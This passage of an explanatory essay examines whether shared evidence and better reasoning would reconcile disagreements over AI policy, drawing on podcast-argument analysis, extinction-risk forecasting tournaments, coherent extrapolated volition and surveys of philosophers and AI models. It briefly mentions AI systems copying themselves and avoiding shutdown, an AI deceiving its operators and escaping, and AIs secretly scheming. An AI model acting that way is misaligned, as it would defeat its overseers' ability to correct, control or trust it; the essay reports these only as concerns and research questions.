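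Such cases are easy to construct. Mongin showed that, in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, they can be built whenever two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. There will then be an event that one person thinks more likely than not and the other thinks less likely than not. Both will like a policy that delivers the first person's preferred outcome if the event happens and the second person's if it doesn't. This result concerns possible policies, and doesn't show how many actual policies have support because people hope for opposite outcomes.

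Economists often assume the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Mongin argues that the principle has no force when people's reasons conflict. In his view, an international body should not pay for the bridge just because everyone wants it, though the conflict is not grounds for refusing either. Voters also often form majorities for incompatible reasons. Mongin thinks this is a problem for the idea that the people should decide, but he does not reject democracy because of it.

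This matters for any plan to have AI combine everyone's preferences into one policy. Mongin discusses a theorem about an adviser who is as consistent as the individuals and always follows their unanimous preferences. Under fairly general conditions, such an adviser must adopt one person's probabilities or one person's values, and under a stricter unanimity rule, no such adviser is possible. The problem goes away if the adviser follows unanimous preferences only where people also agree on the probabilities and values behind them. Mongin finds even that rule unconvincing because of the urn example, in which two people agreed on a probability and both were misled.

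Later work has not removed the difficulty. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who have a range of probabilities in mind instead of a single one. It concludes that a principle closely related to the Pareto principle conflicts with respecting people's tastes, even if everyone has the same range.

Information can also reconcile people, like the two who disagreed about euthanasia only because their forecasts differed. Whether better forecasts would increase or reduce agreement in society depends partly on which of these cases is more common.

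### The arguments of podcast guests

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what arguments about AI are based on. It analyzes 491 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026, in which he interviews scientists, executives and other public figures, usually for two or three hours.

Two language models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, read the source material separately, and a third, from OpenAI, checked their results against it and made the final decision. The models first summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects. They then identified the guest's conclusions and premises, and labelled each premise as one of the five parts of an argument described in the first section. They also added unstated premises that the guest's argument needed. This produced 1,943 conclusions about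 AI, most with four to seven premises.

Next, the researchers chose three debates: whether AI could wipe out humanity, how it would affect jobs, and how it would affect human relationships. They call the last one "S-risk", which usually refers to risks of vast suffering but here means risk to social relationships. In each debate, they paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different guest and used the models to look for contradictions between the two arguments. They counted a contradiction as a root if it would remain after the others were resolved.

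For example, AI researcher Yann LeCun and computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun thinks the danger of AI is overstated, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. The models found seven contradictions between their views, three of them roots: whether superintelligence will arrive gradually, whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether humanity's record of finding countermeasures to new technology applies when there is no second chance. The other four depended on the first root.

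Over all the pairs in which the models located a contradiction, the average make-up of the roots was:

| Type of root | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal belief | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Present fact | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluation | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definition | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |
| Number of pairs | 7,477 | 833 | 255 |

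In the debates about existential risk and jobs, Koçak and colleagues found that most roots of disagreement were causal beliefs or forecasts. Evaluations were roots less often than their share of the guests' premises would suggest. They made up 16.6% of the premises about existential risk but 11.1% of the roots, and 15.8% of the premises about jobs but 6.7% of the roots. Within each topic, optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of value-based and factual premises. Economists likewise differ more over AI's effects than over its pace, as a later section describes.

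Values played a larger part in the debate about relationships, where evaluations made up 33.4% of all contradictions, including those that were not roots, compared with 25.6% of the premises. However, this debate contained only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and the difference was not statistically significant and was even smaller among roots alone. Many of the guests in this debate also did not contradict each other. One person could have held both conclusions in three-quarters of the pairs, compared with fewer than a fifth of the pairs about existential risk.

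Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion app Replika, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman disagree about values. Kuyda reports that 80% of conversations with her product make users feel better. Huberman does not dispute that figure in his argument. He prefers real human contact and thinks it undesirable for AI to replace it, so a larger study of how users feel might not change his mind.

### Altman and Dalio on jobs

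The views of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio on automation show how beliefs and values can mix in one dispute. They spoke on the same podcast more than 300 episodes apart and were not answering each other. Both expect machines to eliminate jobs. Altman concludes that the change will make society better and richer and is no cause for concern. Dalio accepts that automation is beneficial on average but wants governments to treat its effects as an emergency.

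The models found four roots of the disagreement. Two are causal questions: whether the gains will spread or widen inequality, and whether new jobs will replace the old ones without help from policy. The other two are evaluative: whether the transition is desirable on balance, and whether a change that benefits people on average but harms many of them calls for urgent action. Koçak and colleagues presume that evidence could resolve the causal questions and that the other two would need negotiation.

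The evidence for a clash of values is weaker than that sounds. Altman thinks moving people from worse jobs to better ones is good, and Dalio thinks polarisation, disenfranchisement and unequal education are serious harms. Most people would agree with both. Each man may be judging the future he expects, in which case their first evaluative root is really a difference in forecasts. The second is more likely to be a real difference in values, since it concerns what a society owes to those who lose from a change that benefits most people. But Dalio stated neither of the value premises assigned to him, which the models inferred from the rest of his argument, and Altman's argument contains no direct answer to the second.

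### Unstated values, guests and machine coders

The opposite error, missing a value that someone holds, is also possible. Speakers often don't mention values they think are obvious, and the models had to supply 42.5% of all evaluative premises, compared with about 9% of the factual ones. This method can recover a value that an argument needs, but not one that the speaker cares about and had no reason to use. For example, a guest who privately thinks a great future would be worth a one-in-ten risk of extinction can spend the whole interview arguing that the risk is small.

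Many of the conclusions about existential risk are themselves predictions, such as LeCun's claim that people can manage catastrophic risks as the technology develops. People can argue for or against a prediction without making many value judgments. Evaluations would probably have made up more of the roots if the paired conclusions had been about what to do, such as whether to halt development or how to tax AI companies.

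The guests are also a select group, many of them scientists and technologists whom one host invited to talk about science and technology, so their disagreements may not resemble the public's. A truck driver and an AI executive could have the same forecast for self-driving vehicles and want very different outcomes, but they would rarely appear together on this podcast. Knowing what divides experts is still useful because journalists and governments listen to them.

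Using language models as coders is less worrying for extracting arguments than for classifying them. Two doctoral students first extracted arguments by hand from 30 of the summaries and then checked the models' versions. In the first check, in November 2025, one or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. By June 2026, after changes to the method, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, and neither found anything invented. But the students worked from summaries that the models had written, so they could not catch mistakes in the summaries.

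They also did not check the later steps, in which models decided where two arguments clashed and what type of clash it was. The only evidence that those steps are reliable is agreement between models. Both of the first two models found a given contradiction in about 70% to 74% of cases, and when they did, they gave it the same type about 85% of the time. But models that agree could still share a tendency to treat moral claims as causal ones. Such an error would have to be large to overturn the result for jobs, where only one root in fifteen was an evaluation, but it could easily change the comparison with relationships.

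Even if only a small share of roots are evaluative, information may not completely resolve all the other disputes. The debate about existential risk had about 1.7 roots per pair, and a pair with one causal root and one evaluative root would still disagree after evidence had settled the causal one. The proportion of pairs with at least one evaluative root must therefore be at least 11.1%, and may be much higher.

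### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

If experts disagree mainly about forecasts and causes, sharing evidence with each other should bring them closer to agreement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament in which experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other about threats to humanity. AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. Extensive debate barely narrowed the gap between the two groups.

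The institute then tried adversarial collaboration, a more intensive method in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023 it recruited 22 people, 11 concerned about AI and 11 sceptical. The concerned participants were all experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, or by people in the wider effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

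Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover for at least a million years. The median among the concerned participants fell from 25% to 20%, while the median among the sceptics rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Debate explained little of even this small change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six attributed this to growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

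Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. The best one for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. Participants' estimates implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%, averaged over the possible answers.

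That figure is an average, so it doesn't mean that no result could move anyone far. The institute gives the example of a concerned participant who starts at 25% and considers an event with a one-in-five chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it does not, her estimate rises to 29.7%. The average is still

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

A consistent forecaster cannot expect her estimate to move in a particular direction, because if she did, she should move it now. She can still expect new information to change it, but on the questions these participants found, neither side thought a change large enough to close the gap between their estimates was likely.

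### Disagreement about when

The two groups were closer on the distant future. Both thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned and 90% for the sceptics. They also gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, that AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population, or a very low level of well-being. They differed much more on when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with a median of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

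Some sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One participant saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die and a 25% chance, since both were far too high. In the formula, these people have different p but similar u, and they favour the same policy because the danger is so large. Their agreement is more stable than the one between A and B, because neither side would have a reason to abandon it if the true risk turned out to be 1% or 25%.

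In 2025 the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Koçak and colleagues cite it to support their own result because it also traces the dispute to causal models and forecasts instead of moral conflict. They argue that months of direct discussion would have revealed unstated values. But the participants were estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and people can argue about a probability for weeks without revealing whether they would accept the risk. The study is strong evidence that experts disagree about the facts of AI risk, but it gives little reason to think they would agree about what to do if they knew those facts.

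### Who was right so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the predictions of the 2022 tournament's 169 participants with the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. In July 2025 AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

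The results do not show that experts are also right about extinction. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy. Forecasters' accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views about the risk of extinction by 2100.

### Why shared evidence moved people so little

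The 2023 participants had each put in between 25 and 100 hours, and both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. Their disagreement is therefore more likely to have come from different starting assumptions about the world than from a failure to listen. The sceptics assumed that things usually change slowly, which makes sudden extinction improbable. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. 80,000 Hours adds that the groups disagreed about how well humanity can coordinate and how resilient the world is. These assumptions work much like different priors, and Aumann's theorem does not apply to people whose priors differ.

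The groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments are much of a guide to the future, much as B doubts the wage reports when he thinks they could have come out the same way whatever the future holds. No amount of theory would have moved the sceptics far, but they said they would revise their views in response to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

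The podcast contains a similar dispute. The investor Marc Andreessen says that arguments for AI-caused extinction are untestable and contradict themselves, while Yudkowsky describes step by step how an AI might deceive its operators and escape. The models labelled the two roots of this disagreement factual and causal, but no measurement will settle whether an argument deserves to be taken seriously. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their five types include no separate category for disputes about what justifies a belief. Some of the disagreement they count as empirical may therefore be harder to resolve than the label suggests.

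The two sides differed even on what evidence they would accept. The cruxes that mattered most to the concerned group were about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and AI systems visibly seeking power. A breakthrough in alignment could therefore reassure the concerned group without changing the sceptics' views.

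Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. The institute thinks this is mostly reasonable, since a trusted colleague who changes her view has probably learned something. It could also be conformity. Either way, people change their minds more slowly, because everyone may be waiting for someone else to do so first.

Advanced AI could help with several of these obstacles. It could run the experiments that sceptics want, turn a long theoretical argument into predictions that people can check, and answer each person's particular doubts. In experiments described in a later section, conversations with AI systems have already changed people's beliefs, so eight weeks of debate among humans in 2023 may be a poor guide to what is possible. Most of the disagreement about jobs concerns what will happen in the next few years, and payroll records will show who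 was right even if nobody is persuaded beforehand.

Disagreements about the risk of extinction are harder to settle, because the decisive evidence would be the catastrophe itself. People would have to trust an AI's forecast before anyone could check it. A good record on short-run questions would help less than one might hope, because short-run accuracy in the tournament was unrelated to views about 2100. Sceptics might also ask how far to trust an AI system's assurance that systems like it are safe. The institute's next large set of questions will have answers in 2030. Governments may have to decide before then whether to let companies build superintelligence, and officials who share every available fact could still hold estimates of the risk as far apart as 0.12% and 20% when they decide.

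## Whether better reasoning would bring values together

Officials who agreed on every forecast about superintelligence could still disagree about whether to let companies build it, because they might value the possible outcomes differently. But people's values can change when they notice a contradiction, hear a new argument or see more clearly what a choice involves, and advanced AI could help people do far more of this than they do now. In the ideal version, which philosophers call idealised reflection, people work out what they would value with full information, clear reasoning and ample time. Moral convergence would occur if people with different starting values all reached the same values this way.

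### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal built on idealised reflection. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not give him what he wants. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence should similarly predict what humanity would want if people had more knowledge, could think more quickly, had spent longer developing alongside one another and were closer to their own ideals. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

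Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling people's lives with cheesecake.

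The proposal doesn't assume that everyone will converge. Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI leaves the options open, and if those wishes are too chaotic to predict, it is supposed to shut down safely. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that everyone would arrive at one grand moral theory. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, likewise limits the AI to what most extrapolated humans would want in common, such as not being turned into paperclips.

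Convergence could also go badly for a minority. Yudkowsky worried that 80% of humanity might grow into selfish people who vote to exclude the other 20%. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the system, because the programmers would then be imposing their own values on everyone else. He would allow at most a "Last Judge", who could look at the outcome and switch the system off but not change the outcome.

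### Mistakes that reasoning could remove

Some differences in values rest on mistakes. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives several examples. Betty is passionate about a cause, but mostly because she wants to impress a friend, and she would drop it if she understood this. Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but fine to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child. He also sees no moral difference between the two cases, so he has to give up one of these beliefs. An AI system that knew Betty and Giovanni well could point out these problems in minutes.

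It is less clear that this would bring people together. Giovanni would decide that the two cases differ after all, and keep his suit. Someone else with the same three beliefs might decide that buying the suit is wrong, and give away most of her income. Both would then be consistent, but they would disagree about how to live despite starting from the same views.

Better reasoning might also produce new arguments, as well as remove inconsistencies. Bostrom, quoted by Forethought, has speculated that the human brain is poorly suited to philosophy, and that our most celebrated philosophers are "like dogs walking on their hind legs". If so, our failure to settle ethics in more than two thousand years of argument is weak evidence that it can't be settled. A superintelligence might find arguments that no human could have thought of, just as humans have found proofs in geometry that no dog could.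 This comparison assumes, however, that ethics has the same kind of answers as geometry.

### The argument from deference

Even if ideal reasoners had different intuitions, they might agree by deferring to one another. Suppose a woman feels sure that it is good to create extra happy people, then learns that most of a billion others, all as rational and well informed as she is, feel that it is not. She has no special reason to trust her own intuition over theirs. If everyone reasoned this way, they could survey their intuitions each year and act on the result. They would then have the same considered beliefs and act the same way, even though their intuitions still differed.

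Like Aumann's theorem, this argument depends on conditions that may not hold. Averaging many readings helps only if they measure the same thing. If there is no moral truth, the woman's intuition reflects what she cares about, and a billion people who care about something else give her no more reason to change than a billion coffee drinkers would give a tea drinker. Even if there is a moral truth, averaging does not remove errors that everyone shares, such as a bias that came from evolution.

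The organisers would also have to decide whom to survey, which is itself a moral question. If a person could run a million copies of her own mind, or if AI systems had votes, the result would depend on that decision. Some people also think that nobody should defer to others on moral questions, and accepting the survey's result would require them to defer on that question too. The argument works best for people who already believe in a moral truth, trust one another's judgment and agree about who belongs in the survey, but they have little left to disagree about.

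### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

A more radical idea is to let AI systems make the decisions as well as do the reasoning. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for this. Its author, a pseudonymous blogger who wrote it as a visiting scholar at Forethought, thinks AIs could be more virtuous than people, far more intelligent, and fast enough to manage very rapid technological change. Almost all past societies committed grave wrongs without noticing, and it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. For example, wild animals suffer in enormous numbers, and most people have never considered whether that matters.

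Bentham's Bulldog argues that before handing decisions over to AIs, we should have strong evidence that they are not secretly scheming. The AIs should also be better than the best humans at philosophy, have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, be willing to keep revising their values, and have done well with lower-stakes decisions such as running a company. They should follow any moral truths they discover. If there are none, they should act like a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to the support it would have after ideal reflection. In the essay's example, 50% of seats go to a theory that counts the total well-being of everyone who ever lives, 30% to one concerned with how actions affect particular people, and 20% to one that welcomes new people only if their lives are good enough.

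Anthropic has written a similar series of fallbacks for its model Claude. In a passage that Bentham's Bulldog quotes, the company hopes that Claude will follow the true universal ethics if there is one. If there isn't, it hopes Claude will follow any privileged "basin of consensus" that would emerge from the growth of humanity's moral traditions. If there is no such consensus, it hopes Claude will follow the ideals in Anthropic's own document.

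Bentham's Bulldog expects that most people would ignore AIs that merely gave advice about wild animals or digital minds, and cites this as one reason to let AIs make the decisions. Such a handover would stop people's values from determining what happens, without bringing those values together. That would be closer to imposition than to agreement, even if the decisions were excellent.

People might accept such an arrangement for opposite reasons. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that rival groups could all agree to let AIs decide because each believes that it is morally right and that the AIs will see this. Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who are afraid of making a mistake and so might choose to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, expecting everyone to see the light of Islam. He would choose the same procedure but expect a different result. This would be another case of spurious unanimity,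 and it would last only until the procedure produced a verdict.

### What Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote Forethought's essay, think people's values are unlikely to converge, though many people expect them to. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says he was surprised how many people, including some who doubt that there are moral truths, think even a single ruler of the whole world would have quite a good chance of bringing about a near-best future.

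The essay sets a high standard, requiring most people with power to reach the correct view of what is good and be moved to act on it. It also assumes that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible, so two people who agreed about nearly everything could each think the other's ideal world wasted most of the potential value. Settling how to tax AI companies through clearer thinking would require much less agreement.

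Nearly everyone today values health, wealth and autonomy. But Forethought points out that these are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement on them shows little about people's ultimate aims, which may diverge as technology gives people more power to pursue them. Past moral progress is also weak evidence that better reasoning brings values together. People judge history by their current values, so they would see progress however values had changed. The spread of liberal values may owe more to which countries industrialised first, or to what helped their economies, than to better arguments.

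Superintelligent advisers would let people reflect far more, but many might not want the results. A man choosing a birthday present for his wife might suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, he would no longer think her interests more important than a stranger's. He would probably buy the present anyway. Others would allow only reflection that leaves their religion or their love of nature untouched, just as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out.

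### If there is a moral truth

Moral realism seems to offer the best chance of convergence because everyone would be looking for the same truth, and Forethought agrees that it makes shared beliefs more likely. But that truth would not depend on what people want, so it could be far from what they want. Forethought expects that most people would find the correct view weird or even alien.

How people would respond to learning moral truths depends on how moral beliefs relate to motivation. Internalists think that believing something is wrong necessarily makes a person at least somewhat averse to doing it. If so, people might avoid learning a truth that would oblige them to give up things they love, much as some people avoid lectures about charity. Externalists think that a person can sincerely believe something is wrong and be no less inclined to do it. In that case, everyone could learn the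 truth and carry on as before, like people who agree they ought to give more to charity and still don't.

In the externalist case, people would agree about what is good but still have conflicting interests, which they could settle by bargaining or law. The internalist case is more worrying for anyone who hopes that reasoning will bring people together, because the people with the strongest reasons to reflect would also have the strongest reasons to stop reflecting. However, Forethought gives little support for its claim that the moral truth would be alien. If the truth is mostly that suffering is bad, then people have long wanted to act on it.

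Similar doubts apply to AI systems. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) defends the view that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might know which goals are moral and be able to reconsider its own. But if its only final goal is to win football matches for one team, it has no reason to adopt a different goal, because doing so would make those wins less likely. Knowing what is moral would matter to it only if it already cared about being moral.

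Some evidence supports the opposite view. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, which suggests that intelligence helps people see through an evil ideology. But many of the scientists who left Germany, such as Albert Einstein, were in danger from the regime themselves. The scientists had also grown up with ordinary human sympathies, which an AI may lack. The conditions that Bentham's Bulldog sets for a handover are therefore essential to the argument, since intelligence alone would not meet them.

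### If there is no moral truth

Antirealism brings morality closer to what people already want, but it leaves no objective moral truth for them to converge on. On the simplest version, what is good from a person's perspective is what she prefers, and people prefer different things. On a more sophisticated version, it is what she would prefer after idealised reflection. People might still converge if there were one objectively correct way to reflect. But as Forethought observes, a person who doubts that there are objective facts about what is good has little reason to believe in objective facts about how to reflect, so she will reflect in the way that seems best to her.

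Forethought argues that too many questions, which it calls free parameters, would then remain open. Two people might both come to accept classical utilitarianism on reflection, which says that the best world contains the greatest surplus of pleasure over suffering. They would still have to decide which physical structures can have experiences, and which of a vast range of possible experiences, most of which nobody has ever had, are the most pleasant. People who reject utilitarianism would have to decide what besides pleasure matters and how much of one good makes up for the loss of another.

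People reflect on their values in different ways, and correcting mistakes of fact and logic does not settle these differences. When an elegant theory conflicts with a strong intuition, one person abandons the theory while another trusts it. People may also differ about which arguments are persuasive, or about how far they are willing to move from their present values.

The argument is very strong against expecting exact agreement, but weaker against expecting rough agreement. For example, two utilitarians who disagree about the most blissful possible experience would both vote to cure malaria. But some free parameters matter a great deal to decisions about AI. Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and Häggström is about one of these, how much weight to give people who do not exist yet.

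Some people hope that humans would converge on the same values because they share a nature, even if aliens and AIs did not. Forethought considers this middle position less likely than either broad convergence or almost none. Shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same precise values. People would converge only if something external led them to, such as one view having much better arguments, and that should lead aliens and AIs to the same values too.

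### Reflection as a random walk

Forethought's essay also compares moral reflection to a partly random walk through a space of possible views, to explain why present agreement is weak evidence of later agreement. Two people who start from the same place and walk 10 metres in any direction are still close together, but if they walk 100 miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so it may have walked only the first 10 metres.

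A little mathematics shows how much depends on the word "random". Suppose two people begin with the same view, and each step of reflection moves each of them one unit in a random direction. After n steps, the average squared distance between them is 2n, so after 1,000 steps they are typically about 45 units apart. Now suppose that before each random move, both also cover a fraction k of the distance to some common point, because the arguments for it are better. The average squared distance then stops growing and levels off at

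2 / (1 − (1 − k)²).

If k is one tenth, this is about 10.5, and the two people stay around 3 units apart however long they reflect. They would end up just as close if they had started on opposite sides of the space. If they are drawn to different points, they will separate even without randomness.

Whether reflection divides people therefore depends on whether anything pulls them towards the same values, which is what the two sides dispute. The random walk can't show that people will diverge, because it assumes there is no pull of the kind that believers in convergence expect. Forethought mainly uses it to make a more modest point, that people's closeness today is no evidence that they will stay close. It supports that point, but evidence for a pull has to come from elsewhere.

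People might also be drawn towards each other. Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate what people would want if they had grown up further together, and ideal reasoners who deferred to one another would also move closer. Two random walkers drawn together in this way would stay close, but nothing would hold the pair in place. After 1,000 steps, their midpoint would typically be about 22 units from the start, and another pair starting from the same spot would probably end up somewhere else. The agreement within each pair would therefore give its members no reason to think they had discovered anything.

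### Carlsmith on choosing an ideal self

Carlsmith doubts the assumption, made so far in this discussion, that better reasoning would lead each person to a single set of values. He is attracted to the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of her would value, but he thinks it cannot supply the authoritative standard its supporters want.

Full information would turn an ordinary person into something very strange. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. Galaxy Joe can't explain the appeal, beyond saying it is a bit like happiness. Ordinary Joe would rather have happy puppies playing in the grass. Going through the same process would make him agree with galaxy Joe, but brainwashing would also make him agree with his brainwasher.

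People reflecting on their values need some way to tell insight from manipulation. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods and no bad logic but turns most altruists who read it into egoists. An altruist may regard the book as a kind of poison before reading it, then say afterwards that it opened her eyes, so it is unclear whether her ideal self should have read it. The order in which a person reads books or has experiences could also change which values she reaches.

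Carlsmith finds problems with three possible sources of authority for an ideal reflection procedure: the facts, a person's present attitudes and her idealised attitudes. The facts do not determine how much weight to give intuition or empathy. Her present attitudes to reflection may conflict with each other or be mistaken. Appealing to her idealised attitudes is circular, because identifying them requires first choosing a way to idealise her, and almost any procedure, even brainwashing, could leave her approving of it.

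These difficulties arise even for one person, so agreement among billions looks harder still. But Carlsmith allows that reflection could settle a lot, though not everything. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to torture cats or fill the universe with helium, and if all his ideal selves reject an option, that is a good reason for him to reject it now. This fits Yudkowsky's rule that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. People reflecting in different ways might agree on a long list of catastrophes to avoid and still have no common plan for the future.

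### Rawls's burdens of judgment

The philosopher John Rawls asked why free and reasonable people disagree about religion and morality even when they are not selfish, ignorant or illogical. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he listed six causes, which he called the burdens of judgment, and greater intelligence would largely remove only one of them.

Rawls notes that the relevant evidence is often complex and conflicting, which makes it hard to assess. Advanced AI should help a great deal with this, except on questions like extinction, where the decisive evidence might come too late.

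People can also agree on which considerations matter but weigh them differently. Two voters may both care about growth and equality, but one may accept much slower growth than the other for the same gain in equality. An AI could show each voter what her weights imply in a thousand cases, and she might adjust her weights in response. But it could not show that one set of weights is correct unless there is a moral truth about how to weigh growth against equality.

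Concepts are vague, so people who agree that no one should harm a person may disagree about whether a digital mind is a person. A more intelligent reasoner could list every borderline case and propose precise definitions, but someone would still have to choose between them. New kinds of minds would also create more borderline cases.

Rawls thought that people's whole lives shape how they weigh evidence and values, and no two lives are the same. AI could narrow these differences by letting people experience something of how others live. A landlord might change his mind after a vivid simulated year as a tenant. But he would enter the simulation with his own past, and if the order of experiences matters, he and a real tenant could draw different lessons from the same events.

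Moral questions are often hard to judge because there are different kinds of considerations on each side, such as a promise on one and a stranger's life on the other. Intelligence will help if the difficulty is like that of a long calculation. But if the considerations have no common measure, as Berlin believed of some values, a superintelligence would see this more clearly than people do but could not calculate an answer.

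The last burden, which Rawls took from Berlin, is that no society can make room for every value. Cleverly designed institutions could accommodate more ways of life, but people would still have to choose which to leave out.

Rawls still saw a use for reasoning. He thought that people who recognise these burdens will see that others can disagree with them without being stupid or wicked, and will look for political terms that all of them can accept. More intelligent people might find that easier, even if their deeper values never converged.

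### What philosophers came to believe

Professional philosophers have more practice than most people at arguing about values, so a trend towards agreement among them would be some evidence that better reasoning brings values together. The PhilPapers surveys, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, asked them many of the same questions in 2009 and 2020. The share who accepted or leaned towards moral realism rose from 56% to 62%, while the share for antirealism fell from 28% to 26%.

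None of the main moral theories was clearly winning. In 2020, 32% favoured deontology, which is about duties, 31% consequentialism, which is about outcomes, and 37% virtue ethics, which is about character. The 2009 figures were 26%, 24% and 18%, but many more people gave some other answer in that survey, so the increases probably do not mean much. Agreement fell slightly on one of the most discussed cases in ethics, whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The share who would divert it fell from 68% to 63%, and the share who would not rose from 8% to 13%.

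The second survey covered a broader group of philosophers, so small differences between the two may not reflect anyone changing their mind. Eleven years is also a short time in philosophy, and philosophers make their names more by defending distinctive positions than by agreeing with colleagues. The figures fit the view that ethics has no answers to find, but they fit Bostrom's view equally well, since he would expect human philosophers to be stuck. They create a difficulty for Bentham's Bulldog, who suggests surveying professional philosophers to find out whether AIs are better at philosophy than people, because those judges would be split three ways on basic ethical theory.

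### Agreement among AI models

AI models offer another test because they vary so much in ability. If better reasoning leads to common values, more capable models should have more similar values.

More capable language models have more similar values, according to *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The study gave 23 models many pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. The researchers then calculated from the answers how much each model valued each outcome. More capable models also had more consistent preferences. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and yet C to A in fewer than 1% of the sampled cases.

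More recent work finds the same high agreement. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had people and models judge 500 short moral cases and choose reasons for many of their verdicts. The three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, agreed with each other more often than the people did, and also gave more similar reasons. In the table, 1 would mean complete agreement:

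| What was compared | Among people | Among leading models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts, all cases | 0.88 | 0.91 | – |
| Principles cited for everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles cited about duties and excuses | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Reasons given about justice | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Each leading model matched the majority human verdict about 88% or 89% of the time, but often for different reasons. A person might call an action wrong because it broke someone's trust, while a model might call the same action wrong because it was disrespectful. Machidon and colleagues warn that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer. Still, if people and models agree on familiar cases for different reasons, they may disagree on the many unfamiliar ones that society will face in the future.

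Models could come to agree like this without any moral insight, because they learn from much the same text. Suppose that most of the text on some question takes one side, and that each model gives the majority answer with probability q. If their errors are independent, two models will agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

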